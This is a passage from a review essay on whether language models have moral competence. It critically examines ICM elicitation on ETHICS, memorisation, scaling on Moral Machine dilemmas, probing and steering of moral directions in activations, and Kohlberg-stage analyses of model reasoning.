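| Deontology and justice | Llama-3.1-8B | about 58% | about 80% |
| Deontology and justice | Llama-3.1-70B | under 80% | 94% |
| Utilitarian | Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 60% |
| Utilitarian | Mistral-7B | 49% | 60% |
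| Utilitarian | Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 82% |

These scores count each item separately, so they can't be compared with the 2020 scores for justice and deontology, which counted a group as correct only if every item in it was correct.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weak utilitarian results to the difficulty of weighing consequences for different people, but the items only require judging which of two events is more pleasant for the person describing them. One pair compares a game of hide-and-seek in which a little brother giggled throughout to a game that wore him out enough to nap without whining. In 2020, GPT-3 got 73.7 per cent of the utilitarian pairs right when given a few solved examples, so it would be surprising if much newer models could barely do the task. The prompt's wording may explain the low scores, because it starts with the question of which statement is "more useful"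 but then offers the claim that one is "more pleasant", which is a different matter.

A second experiment tested for social bias. Alizadeh and colleagues combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "women have the right to equal pay". A model failed an item if it did not affirm the group's right. On average, the base models failed 11.97 per cent of items and their chat versions 9.85 per cent, while ICM's labels failed 4.1 per cent. The improvement was largest for categories such as race, appearance and social class, and smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

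This is weaker evidence of moral ability than the benchmark results. ICM rewards labels that predict one another, and a statement about women's pay is nearly identical to the same statement about men's pay, so the method will tend to give both the same label whether or not the model understands equality. Some of the failures may also not be moral mistakes, because "have the right" can describe current law, and people in some countries lack rights that the Declaration proclaims. When the researchers changed the wording to "should have the right", failures fell sharply for all the models.

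Alizadeh and colleagues also tried replacing human labels in post-training, after which a model is no longer a base model. They used ICM to label 4,000 Norm Bank items, trained a reward model (a model that scores answers) on those labels, and used it to label the rest of the about 199,000 training items. The final reward model agreed with people on 71.3 to 75.4 per cent of new items, close to the rate for one trained on human labels. An assistant trained with it won 71.7 per cent of comparisons against an assistant trained with the human-labelled version.

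### What the random labels contribute

Wen and colleagues tested whether the large improvement from eight random labels depended on lucky choices by starting the search with labels that were all wrong. On the test of misconceptions, the smaller Llama model's accuracy fell only moderately, because later steps corrected the early mistakes. A set with every label reversed would be just as free of contradictions as the correct one, but it scores lower because the model has learned from its training text what people call true.

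Shrivastava and colleagues gave base models only a few examples with random labels. This closed between 53 and 93 per cent of the gap between the models' zero-shot accuracy and their accuracy with many correctly labelled examples. On a task about which of two replies is more helpful and harmless, one randomly labelled example worked almost as well as a set of correct ones. Random labels contain no information about which answers are right, so the model can't learn the concept from them. It can only learn what kind of document it is completing and what kind of answer comes next.

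This is good evidence for elicitation, but it suggests ICM's elaborate search is less important. Shrivastava and colleagues got most of the remaining improvement simply by feeding the model's own answers back as examples and removing contradictions. They did not test moral items, and Alizadeh and colleagues did not test their base models with randomly labelled examples for comparison. Some of the rise from 65 to 86 per cent on commonsense items probably came from showing the model the task format, and it is unclear how much the search for coherent labels added.

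There are also reasons to be cautious about ICM itself. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on the helpfulness task, accuracy rose to about 75 per cent and then fell to about 46, and other researchers told them they had had similar problems. In the misconceptions test, the rule against contradictions used the correct answers to decide which items had to share a label, so one obvious answer could settle several difficult ones. Grouping the items of a moral benchmark in this way would inflate its scores too.

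Elicitation also has limits. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the number of training examples from about 2,000 to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels improved accuracy by roughly 10 points, while the unsupervised methods gained little or nothing. They think the larger training runs taught the models something new. Delphi's 1.7 million examples probably also taught it more about how the Norm Bank's raters answer than any base model could have learned from ordinary text.

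### Whether the models had seen the answers

A model could also do well because the benchmark was in its training data. The longer commonsense stories in ETHICS come from Reddit, so a model trained on a web crawl may have seen both a story and the readers' verdict on it.

Wen and colleagues considered the same worry about their own tests. They point out that the base models did little better than chance when asked directly, which would be strange if the models had memorised the answers. This argument is weak, because a direct question that fails to bring out a moral concept can also fail to bring out a memorised answer, and the method that elicits the concept might elicit the answer too. Their other points are stronger. They had rewritten two of the benchmarks as true-or-false claims, so the test items no longer looked like the originals, and the method also worked on Anthropic's private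 training data, which was not in the model's pretraining text.

Mistral-7B's 96 per cent on commonsense items is the most suspicious score. It matches the best result for GPT-4.1 in *ProMoral-Bench*, even though Mistral-7B is a small base model that scored 67 per cent when asked directly. The items may be easy, since Hendrycks and colleagues removed any that people disagreed about. Memorisation could also explain part of the score.

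Researchers could check this for OLMo-2, because its training text is open to search. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced phrases in a larger OLMo-2 model's answers to moral questions back to the documents that contained them. More than 90 per cent of the documents matched to its English answers came from a general web crawl. Searching for the ETHICS items in the same way would show how many were in OLMo2-13B's training text. If few turned up, memorisation would be a much less likely explanation for the results as a whole, because OLMo2-13B did about as well as the largest Llama in Alizadeh's tests.

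### Coherence and moral knowledge

Even without memorisation, a coherent set of labels can still be wrong, just as the slave trader's opinions are wrong but largely consistent with one another. ICM finds the distinction that best organises the items according to the model, which may not be the one the researchers had in mind.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested unsupervised elicitation methods on political statements that had two unrelated labels, one for accuracy and one for left or right leaning. Most of the methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when the model was prompted to judge accuracy. One of these was a method similar to ICM that uses less compute and feeds a model's own answers back to it. On comments from a news site, the methods tended to pick out toxicity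 regardless of the prompt.

Something similar may happen with moral dilemmas. In *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, an online discussion of ICM, one commenter described running the method on everyday dilemmas. The labels separated restraint, self-care and keeping to principles from assertive, duty-bound choices that took a risk for a moral end. This is a sensible way to sort dilemmas, but both groups contain defensible choices. This was a single informal run, and the model itself described the two groups. Still, the result fits the idea that right and wrong are the most salient distinction only when the cases are clear-cut.

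The ETHICS results fit this too. A rough sense of good and bad would be enough to answer most of the commonsense items, such as one about feeding a neighbour's dog expired meat. It helps less with the utilitarian pairs, which often compare two pleasant events or two unpleasant ones, and ICM improved least on these items.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) defends the method theoretically. Many false sets of labels are coherent, but a pretrained model gives most of them a low probability because they don't resemble its training text. The paper proves that, within a certain class of methods for learning from few or no labels, favouring coherence as measured by a pretrained model gives the highest guaranteed accuracy. The proof relies on the pretrained model being the closest available approximation to the process that produced the data. That process mostly yields true answers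 in arithmetic, but on moral questions it yields what people write about right and wrong, so there the guarantee concerns agreement with people. If nearly all the training text had defended slavery, a coherent set of labels would probably have defended it too.

ICM's mistakes may also be hard to notice. Wen and colleagues compared its labels with an equally accurate set whose mistakes were random, and the model learned more from ICM's. They suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, some of the mistakes are coherent errors, which follow one rule across many cases. An overall accuracy of 86 per cent doesn't show whether the errors are random or come from a consistent prejudice.

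*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) measures consistency and validity separately. It tests consistency by reversing the order of the options and checking whether a model's verdict stays the same. It tests validity by checking whether the verdict matches the moral of a fable and whether the model resists siding with whoever tells the story. Training models to argue about moral cases and reward their own arguments made them more decisive but also easier to sway.

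Even so, the search produced labels that matched human ones far more often than chance would allow, without having access to the human labels. The prompt did name the concept, with words such as "wrong" and "reasonable", but the models had to apply those words to thousands of different situations, and they could only have learned how from text. This is consistent with Yu and colleagues' finding that post-training adjusted moral directions that already existed in base models. ICM brings out knowledge of what people judge right, or at least of what the mostly Western raters of these benchmarks judge right.

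### Model size

If moral ability comes from prediction, larger models should have more of it, since they predict text better. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 model configurations, ranging from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment in which people from 233 countries made 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Takemoto generated up to 10,000 scenarios for each model by varying nine factors, including the victims' age, number, social status and species.

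For each factor, Takemoto measured how much a change in it altered the probability that the model would spare someone. For instance, if a model spares the young 70 per cent of the time and the old 30 per cent, other things being equal, the effect of age is 0.4. This gives nine numbers for each model, m₁ to m₉, and nine for people, h₁ to h₉. The distance between them is:

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

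The distance between models' choices and people's choices shrank as the number of parameters S grew, following D ∝ S^(−0.10). At that rate, ten times as many parameters reduce the distance by about 21 per cent, and halving it takes about a thousand times as many. Size accounted for half of the variation between models (R² = 0.50 on a logarithmic scale). Models that reason at length before answering were closer to people's choices, and this difference was larger among small models.

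This trend cannot show what pretraining contributes. Takemoto preferred instruction-tuned and chat versions to base models, because base models often gave unusable replies to conversational prompts. A company's larger models may well have had more careful post-training than its smaller ones. Better training methods might have produced an effect of release date. Takemoto found no such additional effect, but 95 per cent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so there was little time for one to appear. The sizes of the commercial models are also estimates.

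A shorter distance from human choices also doesn't always mean better judgement. The factors include social status and physical fitness, so a model can move closer by learning to weigh a stranger's status as people do. Takemoto generated the scenarios by combining factors, so the models are unlikely to have seen the exact cases before, which is an advantage over ETHICS.

Alizadeh compared a few models that had only been pretrained. With ICM, the Llama base model with 70 billion parameters scored about 12 points higher on ETHICS than the one with 8 billion. But Mistral-7B and OLMo2-13B did about as well as the larger Llama, so size cannot be the only factor. The models also differ in their training text, and separating its effect from that of size would require base models of several sizes trained on the same data.

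## What do a model's internal states show, and when do they form?

A base model's score on a moral test depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. Researchers can also study the model without asking it anything, by running it on a sentence and examining its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the text. Studies of base models have found moral information in these activations very early in training. It is harder to show that this information concerns right and wrong and not just, say, unpleasant words, or that the model uses it to reach a judgement.

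### The moral direction in BERT

The search for a moral direction began with BERT, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides of them, whereas a next-token model uses only the text that came before. In *BERT has a Moral Compass*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019) converted questions such as "Should I kill people?" into vectors and measured whether each was closer to a "yes" answer or a "no" answer. They also took questions about a set of verbs and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the questions' vectors varied most. Verbs for things people should do lay towards one end of this direction and verbs for things they shouldn't do towards the other.

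A later paper from the same group, *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021), compared the direction with people's opinions. An action's score was the dot product u·m, where u is the vector for the action and m is the moral direction, scaled so that "kill people" scored −1. The scores correlated at 0.78 (1 would be a perfect match) with the yes-or-no answers of 29 students, and at 0.79 with those of 234 online participants. "Killing time" scored 0.4, so the score did not depend only on the word "kill". The better of two actions also scored higher in 84 per cent of 966 pairs from the commonsense part of ETHICS.

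Some of the mistakes were large. "Eating meat" scored −0.6, the same as stealing a friend's girlfriend, although the online participants mostly approved of it. "Helping old people" scored only 0.1.

The result also depended partly on the choice of verbs. Schramowski and colleagues took them from lists of the verbs most strongly associated with positive and negative words, so the verbs differed mainly in how good or bad they sounded. When they used randomly chosen verbs instead, the main direction correlated only moderately, or not at all, with people's answers.

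We also can't credit the result to pretraining alone, because the researchers used Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT modified so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022) first tried the method on several models by averaging their vectors for each word, but good agreement with people came from models adapted to represent whole sentences, as Sentence-BERT is.

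### Moral foundations in base models

Yu and colleagues looked for moral directions in seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and in the instruction-tuned version of each. They calculated each foundation's direction v by subtracting averages, as in the earlier example for Care.

In the main test, the comparison scenarios described breaches of convention, so that v would reflect more than rule-breaking. Each group had a little over 200 scenarios. GPT-5-mini wrote most of them in the style of an existing psychological test, with items such as a girl laughing at another student who forgets her lines in a school play. The scenarios were similar in length across groups, and there was no consistent difference in tone. The Loyalty scenarios sounded more positive than the breaches of convention, and the Authority scenarios sounded more negative.

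A direction built from tidy one-sentence scenarios might reflect only their style. To check this, Yu and colleagues ran the models on Reddit posts that people had labelled with a single foundation, and calculated each post's score v·h. They compared these scores with those of non-moral posts using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other group's distribution. They divided this distance by the standard deviation of scores within the groups to make models comparable, so a result of 0.5 means half a standard deviation.

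Yu and colleagues found a separation, ranging from 0.16 to 0.71, in all 35 combinations of a base model and a moral foundation. These models had only been pretrained, so the directions must have come from pretraining.

However, the separations are modest. The researchers also report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen moral post scores higher than a randomly chosen non-moral one. A direction that did no better than chance would score 50 per cent. The weakest separations were just above 55 per cent, and the median was 56 per cent for Loyalty and 61 per cent for Authority.

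Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because Yu and colleagues reported the layer with the largest separation for each combination, and considered only layers where the moral posts scored higher than the others, as expected. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, a third of the layers failed that condition. This selection makes some positive separation almost inevitable, so the size of the separation is more informative than its appearance 35 times out of 35. However, moving from short invented scenarios to rambling Reddit posts is a demanding test, and a model may represent a foundation well in ways that this one direction doesn't capture.

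Post-training strengthened some directions and weakened others. It increased the separation for Care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B and for Sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral-7B, but reduced all five separations in Qwen2.5-7B, by between 0.09 and 0.34. Yu and colleagues compared the models at the layer where the base model did best, which favours the base model. However, the Qwen models' highest separations across all layers also tended to fall or stay about the same. Post-training also made the Llama models more consistent, reducing the share of layers where the scores were reversed from 33 to 4 per cent in the smaller model and from 25 to 3 per cent in the larger one.

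To interpret the directions, Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the ten features closest to each one. GPT-5.1 described the web texts that activated each feature most, and experts in the theory checked the descriptions. Some features fit their foundation well. In an instruction-tuned Llama, for example, a feature for graphic descriptions of suffering lay close to Care. Others look more like topics. One Authority feature responded to job titles such as "assistant professor", and one Fairness feature to discussions of the quality of scientific studies. In the base version, a Sanctity feature responded to Christian education for children. A direction can therefore separate moral posts from others partly by detecting subjects that people often moralise about.

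### How the foundations relate to one another

Yu and colleagues present their results as support for the view that morality has several distinct parts and isn't only about harm. But each of the 35 comparisons compared one foundation with non-moral text, so they can't show that the foundations differ from one another. A separate comparison between foundations found that all 14 models hardly distinguished Loyalty from Authority, which were only 0.06 to 0.27 standard deviations apart.

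*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, a study from August 2026, addressed the question more directly, using the usual five foundations plus Liberty. For each foundation, it trained a probe to tell moral sentences from closely matched neutral ones, using activations from OLMo-2 1B, a base model with about 1.5 billion parameters. It then measured the angles between the probes' directions. The average cosine was about 0.26, on a scale where 1 means two directions coincide and 0 means they are at right angles. That corresponds to an angle of roughly 75 degrees, so the six moral directions were mostly separate but had something in common.

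Any six concepts might share that much, so the study repeated the procedure with sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. The average cosine between their directions was 0.013, almost exactly a right angle, so the method does not make all directions look related. But these six concepts have little to do with one another, so the comparison does not show that the foundations share something specifically moral. Moral sentences tend to be emotional, and directions for fear, disgust and anger might share just as much. The study acknowledges this possibility but did not test it.

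The directions also depended on which sentences the study used. For the larger OLMo-2 7B, it calculated a second set of directions from 30 scenarios that psychologists had written and tested. The two directions for the same foundation had cosines between 0.07 (Authority) and 0.21 (Liberty). Random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.02, so the two sets agreed more than chance would explain, but most of each direction was specific to its sentences. With only five scenarios per foundation, some of the mismatch was probably noise.

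Neither study found the theory's division into individualizing and binding foundations overall, but they disagree about what takes its place:

| Foundations | The theory | Yu and colleagues | *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care and Fairness | Same group | Fairness closer to Authority than to Care in 12 of 14 models | Paired at layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B |
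| Loyalty and Authority | Same group | Very close in all 14 models | Closest pair at layer 7 |
| Care and Sanctity | Different groups | Sanctity far from the other four in 12 of 14 models | In the same group at 10 of 16 layers |

The two studies may disagree about Sanctity because one compared the scores of Reddit posts and the other compared the angles between probes. The August study's result fits the theory better than its summary suggests. At layer 7, Care and Fairness formed one group, and Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity formed another. Only Liberty, which the five-foundation version of the theory leaves out, was in the wrong group. This is weak support for the theory because other layers grouped the foundations differently, and the conclusion depends a lot on which foundations and layers a researcher considers.

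Both studies imposed the theory's categories on the models by training on sentences that people had already sorted. When the August study used an algorithm to group OLMo-2 7B's activations for moral sentences without labels, the groups barely matched the foundations, scoring at most 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. So a concept can be easy to read from a model's activations without being salient enough for the activations to group by it. ICM's success suggests that the distinction between right and wrong is more salient than the distinction between, say, Loyalty and Fairness.

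### Dilemmas

The August study also included dilemmas in which two foundations conflict. In one, Care conflicts with Authority when a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more agony. The study used 20 dilemmas for each of the 15 pairs of foundations and trained one probe per pair to distinguish the dilemmas from matched neutral sentences.

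To see whether a dilemma's direction d combined the directions of its two foundations, the study projected d onto the plane that contains them both and squared the length of the result:

S = ‖projection of d onto the plane‖²

If d has length one, S is the share of d that the two foundations account for. For example, if d extends 0.24 along each axis of the plane, S is 0.24² + 0.24², or about 0.12. In the study, S also averaged about 0.12, taking the best layer for each pair. Planes for foundations that weren't involved in the dilemma accounted for about 0.04. The two relevant foundations contributed almost equally on average.

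*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* concludes from this that the model represents the tension in a dilemma rather than a settled judgement. The equal contributions suggest that the model represents both sides of the conflict. But the probes learned only to distinguish dilemmas from neutral sentences, so they could have missed a verdict about which side should win, even if the model had reached one. The study also suggests that much of the remaining 88 per cent reflects the storytelling style of the dilemmas, so it's unclear how much of it represents conflict.

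### When moral information appears

Researchers probe checkpoints saved during training to find out when a base model learned something, which they can't determine from the finished model alone. According to Reblitz-Richardson's *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), Qian and colleagues established this approach in 2024. They trained probes on 360 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model to track five aspects of trustworthiness, and found that the model first fitted its data and then compressed what it had learned.

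Reblitz-Richardson, who also wrote the August 2026 study, applied the approach to moral content in OLMo-2 1B, using 37 checkpoints spaced 1,000 steps apart over the first 36,000 training steps. The model trained on about 76 billion tokens in that period, or about 2.1 billion per 1,000 steps.

The simplest test used 240 pairs of sentences that differed in one morally loaded word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". A harder test used 200 pairs in which the main action stayed the same and its moral status depended on milder words around it. For example, a woman lies to her parents either to protect her younger brother or to humiliate him. Reblitz-Richardson also tested sentiment and grammar, and recorded when the probes' average accuracy across layers first reached 70 per cent:

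| What the probe had to detect | First step at 70% | Tokens by then | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Accuracy from word counts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | 1,000 | 2 billion | 96% | 86% |
| Sentiment | 2,000 | 4 billion | 98% | 80% |
| Moral status that depends on context | 5,000 | 11 billion | 77% | 63% |
| Grammatical errors | 6,000 | 13 billion | 77% | 59% |

The third row is an average over four ways of dividing the sentences into training and test sets. The individual results ranged from 4,000 to 7,000 steps.

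All of this happened very early, since 11 billion tokens is about half of one per cent of the roughly 2.2 trillion the finished model learned from. The moral directions in the August study also formed early. Their average cosine rose from 0.06 before training to 0.34 by step 5,000, then fell gradually to 0.29 by step 36,000.

The probe's early success with morally loaded words is weak evidence that the model had learned anything about morality. A probe can reach high accuracy by learning to separate words like "betrayed" from words like "greeted", and at step 1,000 a classifier that only counted words was more accurate than the probe (86 per cent compared with 76). The table may also rank the tests by difficulty rather than show the order in which the model learned these things, because the probe succeeded earlier on sets of sentences that were easier to sort by their words alone.

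### The transfer test

Reblitz-Richardson therefore relied on a different test to show that the model combined words to work out an action's moral status. The 200 context-dependent pairs came in four types, which varied:

- the motive for an action, such as lying to protect or to humiliate
- the person it affected, such as giving a last loaf to a hungry or a wealthy stranger
- its consequence, such as keeping a secret so that a sister stays safe or stays hurt
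- the roles involved, such as a judge accepting a gift to free an innocent or a guilty prisoner.

The probe was trained on three types and tested on the fourth, which shared almost none of the deciding words with the others, so memorising "humiliate" would not help it classify the wealthy stranger example. On the finished model, the probe averaged 85 per cent on the unseen type, while a classifier based on word counts scored 60 per cent. Across the early checkpoints, the probe's accuracy rose from 55 per cent before training to 67 per cent at step 2,000 and 78 per cent at step 5,000, then levelled off at around 82 per cent by step 9,000, or 19 billion tokens.

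This is better evidence than the onset times, but the word-count classifier is a weak baseline. It treats "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" as unrelated symbols, whereas a language model learns that all three are unpleasant. A probe could transfer from one type of sentence to another just by detecting unpleasant words, whatever their role in the sentence. A fairer baseline would represent which words have similar meanings but not how they combine. The probe worked best in the middle layers, 8 to 10 of 16, which suggests that the model had combined words to some extent by then, since information about individual words is available from the start.

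Some of the labels are also debatable. Giving bread to a wealthy stranger is odd, but few people would call it wrong. A judge who accepts a gift to free an innocent prisoner has still taken a bribe. A probe that matches these labels may be detecting which sentence sounds nicer.

The lower accuracy on context-dependent sentences could reflect a limit of the small model or of the probe. Reblitz-Richardson averaged the activations over all the words in a sentence, which loses much of the information about word order. Testing larger models the same way would help show which.

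### Noise and robustness

Once a probe reaches 95 per cent, its accuracy can hardly rise further, even if the model goes on improving what the probe detects. Reblitz-Richardson therefore added random noise to the activations and measured how much it took to make the probe fail. The critical noise for a layer is:

σ* = the smallest σ at which the accuracy on h + ε falls below 60 per cent

Here ε is random noise with standard deviation σ. If σ* is low, the representation is "fragile", because a little noise hides the difference between moral and neutral sentences.

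For the morally loaded words, accuracy stayed at about 95 per cent from step 4,000 to step 36,000, while the average critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7. Later layers also withstood much more noise than early ones. The model's moral representations seemed to be changing a great deal in ways that accuracy did not measure.

Most of this was an effect of activation size. Activations in OLMo-2 1B are about eight times larger in late layers than in early ones. Suppose that moral and neutral sentences lie 1 unit apart in an early layer, so that noise of size 3 hides the difference. If a late layer contains the same pattern at eight times the size, the gap is 8 units, and the same noise obscures it much less. When Reblitz-Richardson scaled the noise to the size of each layer's activations, the average critical noise barely changed after step 4,000, going from 13.8 to 15.0. The scaling also reduced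 the ratio of late-layer to early-layer critical noise at step 36,000 from about 7 to about 2.

The context-dependent sentences showed the same pattern. After accuracy levelled off, their average critical noise fell from 6.6 to 1.8, but the corrected figure stayed roughly flat, going from 4.1 to 5.9.

So the corrected measure gives little evidence that either kind of moral information became much more or less robust once the probes could detect it well. This does not rule out other kinds of moral learning later, because both tests measured only whether a probe could tell two versions of a sentence apart.

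### Stories and bare moral statements

To see how the kind of text affects what a model learns about morality, Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned copies of the checkpoint from step 1,000 on three collections: fables and fairy tales by Aesop, the Grimms and Andersen; repetitive moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong"; and, for comparison, writing by Darwin.

Afterwards, the probes' best accuracy was almost the same for all three, at 74 per cent for the stories and 75 for the other two. The copy trained on bare statements was more fragile, with an average critical noise of 5.63, compared with 7.38 for the stories and 6.94 for Darwin. But its activations were also smaller, so Reblitz-Richardson repeated the comparison with a more precise measure that corrected for scale. The copy trained on bare statements was still the most fragile, but the gap between the conditions shrank by about two-thirds.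 The remaining difference between stories and statements was 0.44, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.91, so it was only just distinguishable from zero.

Reblitz-Richardson attributes this to the model memorising the statements as strings of words. Its loss on them fell from 5.5 to 1.0, while its loss on the stories fell only from 4.3 to 4.0. This fits the idea that a model learns more about betrayal from predicting text that shows it in many different situations than from predicting repeated statements that it is wrong. But the experiment doesn't show that stories are a good way for models to learn morality. Darwin's writing gave much the same results as the fairy tales, so varied prose of any kind may be enough to avoid the fragility. The fine-tuning texts were also tiny, at 250,000 to 500,000 tokens, and none led to higher probe accuracy than the others.

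### Detecting information and using it

Researchers usually keep probes simple. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a complex probe might compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the activations. A simple probe avoids that problem, but it still can't show whether or how the model uses the information. In the models that Liga and colleagues studied, for example, information about which standard applied to a case had little influence on the verdicts. Probes for toxicity and directions that separate true from false statements have the same limitation.

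Steering tests for influence directly. Yu and colleagues steered all 14 models while they answered a questionnaire about moral attitudes on a scale from 1 to 5. They calculated each answer as the average rating, weighted by the probability p(t) that the model gave to each option t:

rating = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + 3·p(3) + 4·p(4) + 5·p(5)

This picks up small shifts in probability even when the model's most likely answer stays the same. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, adding the direction raised the ratings for that foundation and subtracting it lowered them, roughly in proportion to the amount added or subtracted. The researchers limited this amount to 20 per cent of the activations' usual size. Within that limit, scores on a general knowledge test fell by no more than 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked, so the changes in ratings were not simply a result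 of general damage to the models.

The consistency of the effects is more impressive than their size. Yu and colleagues tried every layer and chose the one with the steepest reliable response, so this too is a best case. For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, they report a slope of 0.41, so the strongest permitted push changed the rating by about 0.08 points (0.20 × 0.41). After post-training, the slope was 1.42, and the same push moved the rating by about 0.28 points. Post-training made the Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral models easier to steer, but the Qwen models two to four times harder.

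A further test was whether steering affected more than the answers to one questionnaire. Judging by how these attitudes tend to go together in people, pushing a model towards Care and away from Authority should make it value benevolence more and tradition less on a different questionnaire. The answers shifted in the expected direction in 76 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. They did so every time in the base versions of Qwen2.5 and never in the base version of Mistral-7B. Answers to a question about political views shifted in the expected direction in only 4 of the 14 models.

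Steering can also mislead, because a model may respond to a change in its internal states that never occurs in normal use. In the August 2026 study, the largest effects came from changes far stronger than any the model would normally encounter, and the study did not compare them with changes in random directions. Liga and colleagues removed components instead of adding anything, and compared the results with those of removing random components, so their study is better evidence of what models ordinarily rely on. Yu and colleagues' results concern the attitudes a model expresses on a questionnaire. It would take separate tests to learn whether the same directions affect how the model judges an unfamiliar case or acts as an agent.

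## Is it reasoning, or repeating moral language?

Steering can change the moral attitudes a model expresses, but this doesn't show whether the arguments it writes affect its verdicts. Suppose someone asks a model whether to tell a friend that her husband is having an affair. The model writes about honesty, loyalty and the friend's right to make her own choices, then recommends telling her. It may have weighed those considerations, or it may only have produced the phrases that usually appear in such advice. In the second case, it might have written an equally well-written paragraph for keeping quiet.

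Haas and colleagues describe the "facsimile problem" in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning or reproducing patterns from its training data.

Suppose Priya promised to drive her neighbour to hospital but stayed at home to watch a film, and a model answers that this was wrong because she broke a promise. Several tests would help to show whether that reason did any work:

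- **New cases.** The model should also judge well in cases unlike those in its training text. May told UAB Reporter that models already know the standard test questions and the published commentary on them, so he and his co-authors want questions that models have never seen.
- **Relevant and irrelevant changes.** As with the lost wallet, the verdict should respond only to changes that matter. It should soften if Priya stayed at home because her son had a high fever, but not if her name is Anna or the question is multiple-choice. May and his co-authors cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions in open-ended and multiple-choice formats.
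- **Agreement between reasons and verdict.** If the model writes that the promise outweighed everything else, it should not go on to approve of what she did. *Position* (2026) points out that even studies that assess a model's justifications typically don't test whether they support its decision.

### Kohlberg's stages

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg divided moral development into six stages, based on the reasons people give. His best-known dilemma asks whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug he cannot afford to save his dying wife. Someone at stage 1 might answer no because Heinz would go to prison, and someone at stage 6 might answer yes because a life matters more than property. Kohlberg scored only the reason, so people at any stage can give either answer.

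Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave 13 models the Heinz dilemma and five other classic ones, such as whether a doctor should tell a patient the truth. They used three kinds of prompt and had another language model assign each answer to a stage:

| Stage | What the reasons appeal to | Models' answers | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | 0% | 5% |
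| 2 | Self-interest | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | Other people's expectations | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | Rules and laws | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | Rights and social agreements | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | Universal principles | 31% | 5% |

The two highest stages accounted for 86 per cent of the models' answers, whereas most people are at stage 4 or below. Even the smallest of the 13 models, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17, and the others also averaged between 5 and 6. Averages for the six dilemmas ranged only from 5.28 to 5.61, and asking a model to answer as a moral philosopher made no statistically significant difference.

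Kasat and colleagues argue that if models were really reasoning about morality, smaller models would reason at lower stages and different dilemmas would produce different kinds of reasons. They call the pattern they found instead "moral ventriloquism". In their view, post-training rewards answers that mention rights and dignity, so models learn the style of mature moral argument without the reasoning behind it.

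Other explanations are possible. Philosophers and psychologists have written about these dilemmas for decades, so a model that predicts text well would discuss them in similar terms whether or not it could reason about them. There is also no obvious reason for a system that learns from adults' writing to pass through the stages of a child's development. The human baseline is rough too. Kasat and colleagues cite the Moral Machine as a source for it, but that experiment recorded people's choices about car crashes, not their reasons.

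Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that their argument may be circular, because Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what developers train assistants to express. As a partial check, they point to a model specialised for coding, which should have had less moral training. The model used fewer moral words, but its average stage was 5.33, higher than GPT-4o's 5.22. This result gives little support to the idea that moral post-training produces the high scores.

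The claim that the models' answers to different dilemmas are logically indistinguishable goes too far. An argument about a broken promise and one about an overcrowded lifeboat can both appeal to rights and still be based on the details of each case.

A more direct test compared the models' reasons with their choices. The two were strongly associated overall (Cramér's V was 0.61, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). Some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave stage 5 or 6 reasons for actions that the researchers matched to stage 3 or 4. This mismatch may be empty rhetoric, but it is hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages don't determine a verdict. Someone can appeal to universal principles and still conclude that Heinz should obey the law.

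### Small changes in wording

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested whether models notice when a small change in wording alters the meaning of a case. They took 30 moral scenarios from earlier psychological studies and changed a few words, or sometimes a single letter. They asked 374 people and four models to rate the original or reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

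| Scenario, with the change | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Helping a man in a wheelchair across → into a busy intersection | 3.32 → 1.76 | 3.76 → 3.60 |

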